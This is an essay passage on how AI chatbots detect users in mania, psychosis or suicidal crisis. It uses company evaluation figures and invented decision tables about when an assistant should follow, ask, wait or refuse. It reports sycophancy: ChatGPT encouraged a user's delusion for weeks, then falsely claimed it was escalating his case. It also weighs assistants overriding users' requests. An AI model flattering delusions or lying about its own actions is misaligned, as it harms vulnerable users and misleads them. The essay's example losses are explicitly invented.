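Chatbot companies have to guess people's modes when far more is at stake than a meal. A user may be manic, psychotic or suicidal, and each of these states changes what a request means. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of one in a given week. Raicu, in *About chatbot psychosis*, notes that the company's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, which allows a conversion into people:

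| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible unhealthy attachment to the chatbot | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, and none of these figures is a count of diagnoses. OpenAI warns that the figures may change significantly as its methods improve, because small differences in measurement have a large effect on estimates of something so rare.

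Because mania and psychosis are rare, a detector will also produce mostly false alarms, just as most positive tests for a rare disease are wrong. Suppose, with invented accuracy figures, that a detector catches 90% of users in mania or psychosis and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 users, 70 are in such a state and the detector finds 63 of them. It also flags 999 others, so only 6% of the people it flags are in either state. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the system does next, since showing someone a helpline number they don't need does almost no harm, while wrongly telling their family that they may be suicidal does a great deal.

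OpenAI's published tests mostly measured what the chatbot wrote in difficult conversations. On more than 1,000 hard cases involving mental health, an automated grader found that the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the August 2025 version. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses and found that the updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer bad ones than the older GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was acceptable, so the standard for a good response is imprecise. These scores also leave out people whose distress the system never notices.

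Anthropic published similar tests of its Claude models in late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but to only 86% of scenarios that unfolded over several messages. In the longer tests, Anthropic checked, among other things, whether the model asked clarifying questions. The company also had the model take over real conversations partway through, to see whether it could change course. It did so appropriately 91% of the time when the user had mentioned mental health struggles or self-harm. In a broader set of conversations where an older Claude might have been flattering the user, it corrected course only 10% of the time. Not all of those conversations needed correcting, but Anthropic accepts that the result leaves significant room for improvement. It attributes the result partly to a trade-off between warmth and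 pushback.

That last weakness matters for delusions, because a chatbot that keeps agreeing helps keep the person in that mode. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reviewed more than a million words between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a man it had encouraged for nearly a month to believe that the fate of the world depended on him. When Adler ran OpenAI's own safety tools on the transcripts, they repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages. The problem was detectable, but nothing in the conversation changed as a result. When Brooks finally asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, it falsely told him that it was escalating the case inside OpenAI.

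The companies have since added several responses. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to slower reasoning models, which follow safety guidelines more consistently. ChatGPT also points people to crisis lines, suggests breaks in long sessions and is meant to avoid affirming delusions. On Claude's website, a small separate model scans conversations and brings up a banner with local helplines. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reports that OpenAI also wanted to catch subtler cues, such as a user feeling invincible after going without sleep, and that the company admitted its safeguards became less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced an update aimed at risks that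 emerge gradually.

Outside tests have had mixed results. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that an MIT laboratory found the newer model significantly better in simulated crises, and that safety researchers had proposed break reminders months before the company adopted them. Common Sense Media (2026), a group that assesses technology for children, tested Claude in March with accounts for 13- to 17-year-olds, although Anthropic requires users to be adults. Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm, and continued to do so when they pushed back or changed the subject. But it often misjudged whether to inform, listen or refer someone elsewhere, and Common Sense Media advises teenagers not to use it for emotional support. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the same group gave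 OpenAI's version for teenagers that rating in October after it failed in five key areas. That month, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that ChatGPT's alerts to parents had not worked.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a newer safeguard that lets adults plan for a crisis in advance by naming a friend or relative whom the company may notify. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may contact this person and suggests ways for the user to reach out first. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish in under an hour, and can send the contact a short notice without details of the chat.

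This answers much of the charge of paternalism, since the user chose the contact while well. But the user can remove the contact at any time, including during the crisis the arrangement is for, although a permanent contact would be worse for someone fleeing an abusive partner. The arrangement also depends on the reviewers keeping up, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep pace with the disturbing messages it had to read.

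### Follow, ask, wait or refuse

The food assistant can choose between the same kinds of response at midnight. It puts the probability that the person is tempted at 88%. Suppose it also estimates that they would regret 60% of the orders they make when tempted. The chance that this doughnut is a lapse is then 0.88 × 0.6, or about 53%. The losses below are all invented, and they use the same units in which a healthy meal was worth 10 to the person and a doughnut 6.

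| What the assistant does | Cost if they really want it | Cost if it is a lapse | Expected cost | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the doughnut | 0 | 4 | 2.1 | Until the kitchen starts |
| Orders a healthy meal instead | 6 | 0 | 2.8 | Until the kitchen starts |
| Asks, and they always answer candidly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Nothing to undo |
| Asks, and they admit 30% of lapses | 0.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 | Only if they speak up in time |
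| Waits ten minutes, and half of lapses pass | 1 | 3 | 2.1 | Yes, apart from the wait |
| Follows an instruction they gave at lunch | 3 | 0 | 1.4 | If they can revoke it |
| Declines, so that they must order it themselves | 1.5 | 3 | 2.3 | Yes |

If the person answers candidly, asking is the best choice whenever the chance of a lapse is between 12.5% and 92%. Asking has a loss of 0.5 whatever the answer is. Ordering the doughnut has an expected loss of 4 × the chance of a lapse, and replacing it has an expected loss of 6 × the chance that the person really wants it. Below that range, the assistant should place the order without asking, since a question every night would bother the person more than an occasional regretted doughnut.

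But the person answering the question is also the one being tempted, so they may not admit to a lapse. If they admit only 30% of lapses, asking beats guessing only when the chance of a lapse is between about 42% and 62%. If they admit fewer than about 21%, asking never beats guessing. The wording matters too, given what Cheng and colleagues found. "Are you sure you want to risk your health?" might get a different answer from "The usual doughnut?", and the assistant wouldn't learn much from either answer about what the person wants.

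The instruction from lunch does well in the table because the person gave it before temptation set in. Following it when they really do want the doughnut carries a loss of 3, half that of a substitution the assistant thought up, on the assumption that people mind a rule less when it is their own. Relying on it also means assuming that the person at lunch has the right to bind the person at midnight. An assistant can make this easier to accept by asking at lunch how the person wants it to treat later requests that conflict with the instruction.

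Waiting works only if the delay outlasts the mode. Ten minutes may be enough for a craving that a photograph set off, but not for one that lasts all evening. Similarly, a cancellation period lets a person reverse a mistake, but they won't use it if they are still tempted when it ends.

The ranking changes when the mistake is large and permanent. Suppose someone tells an assistant at three in the morning that they haven't slept for days and feel invincible, and asks it to move their savings into a stranger's business. Say there is a 10% chance that they are manic, in which case the transfer does 1,000 units of harm (again, every number is invented). Following the request has an expected harm of 100. Asking a question first does 1 unit of harm, but if only 5% of manic people would back down when asked, the expected harm is still 96. Holding the transfer for a day does 10 units of harm and helps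 in only a fifth of episodes, because mania can last for weeks, so the expected harm is 90. Refusing does 60 units of harm if the person is well, for an expected harm of 54. The least harmful option is to hold the transfer and call someone the person named in advance. If that does 20 units of harm and prevents four in five of the bad transfers, the expected harm is 40.

With a 1% chance of mania, the order reverses. The expected harm is 10 for following the request, 10.5 for asking, 22 for calling the contact and 59 for refusing. An assistant that treated every unusual transfer as a symptom would do more harm than one that never intervened, so the case for intervening depends on how far the evidence has raised the probability of mania above the base rate.
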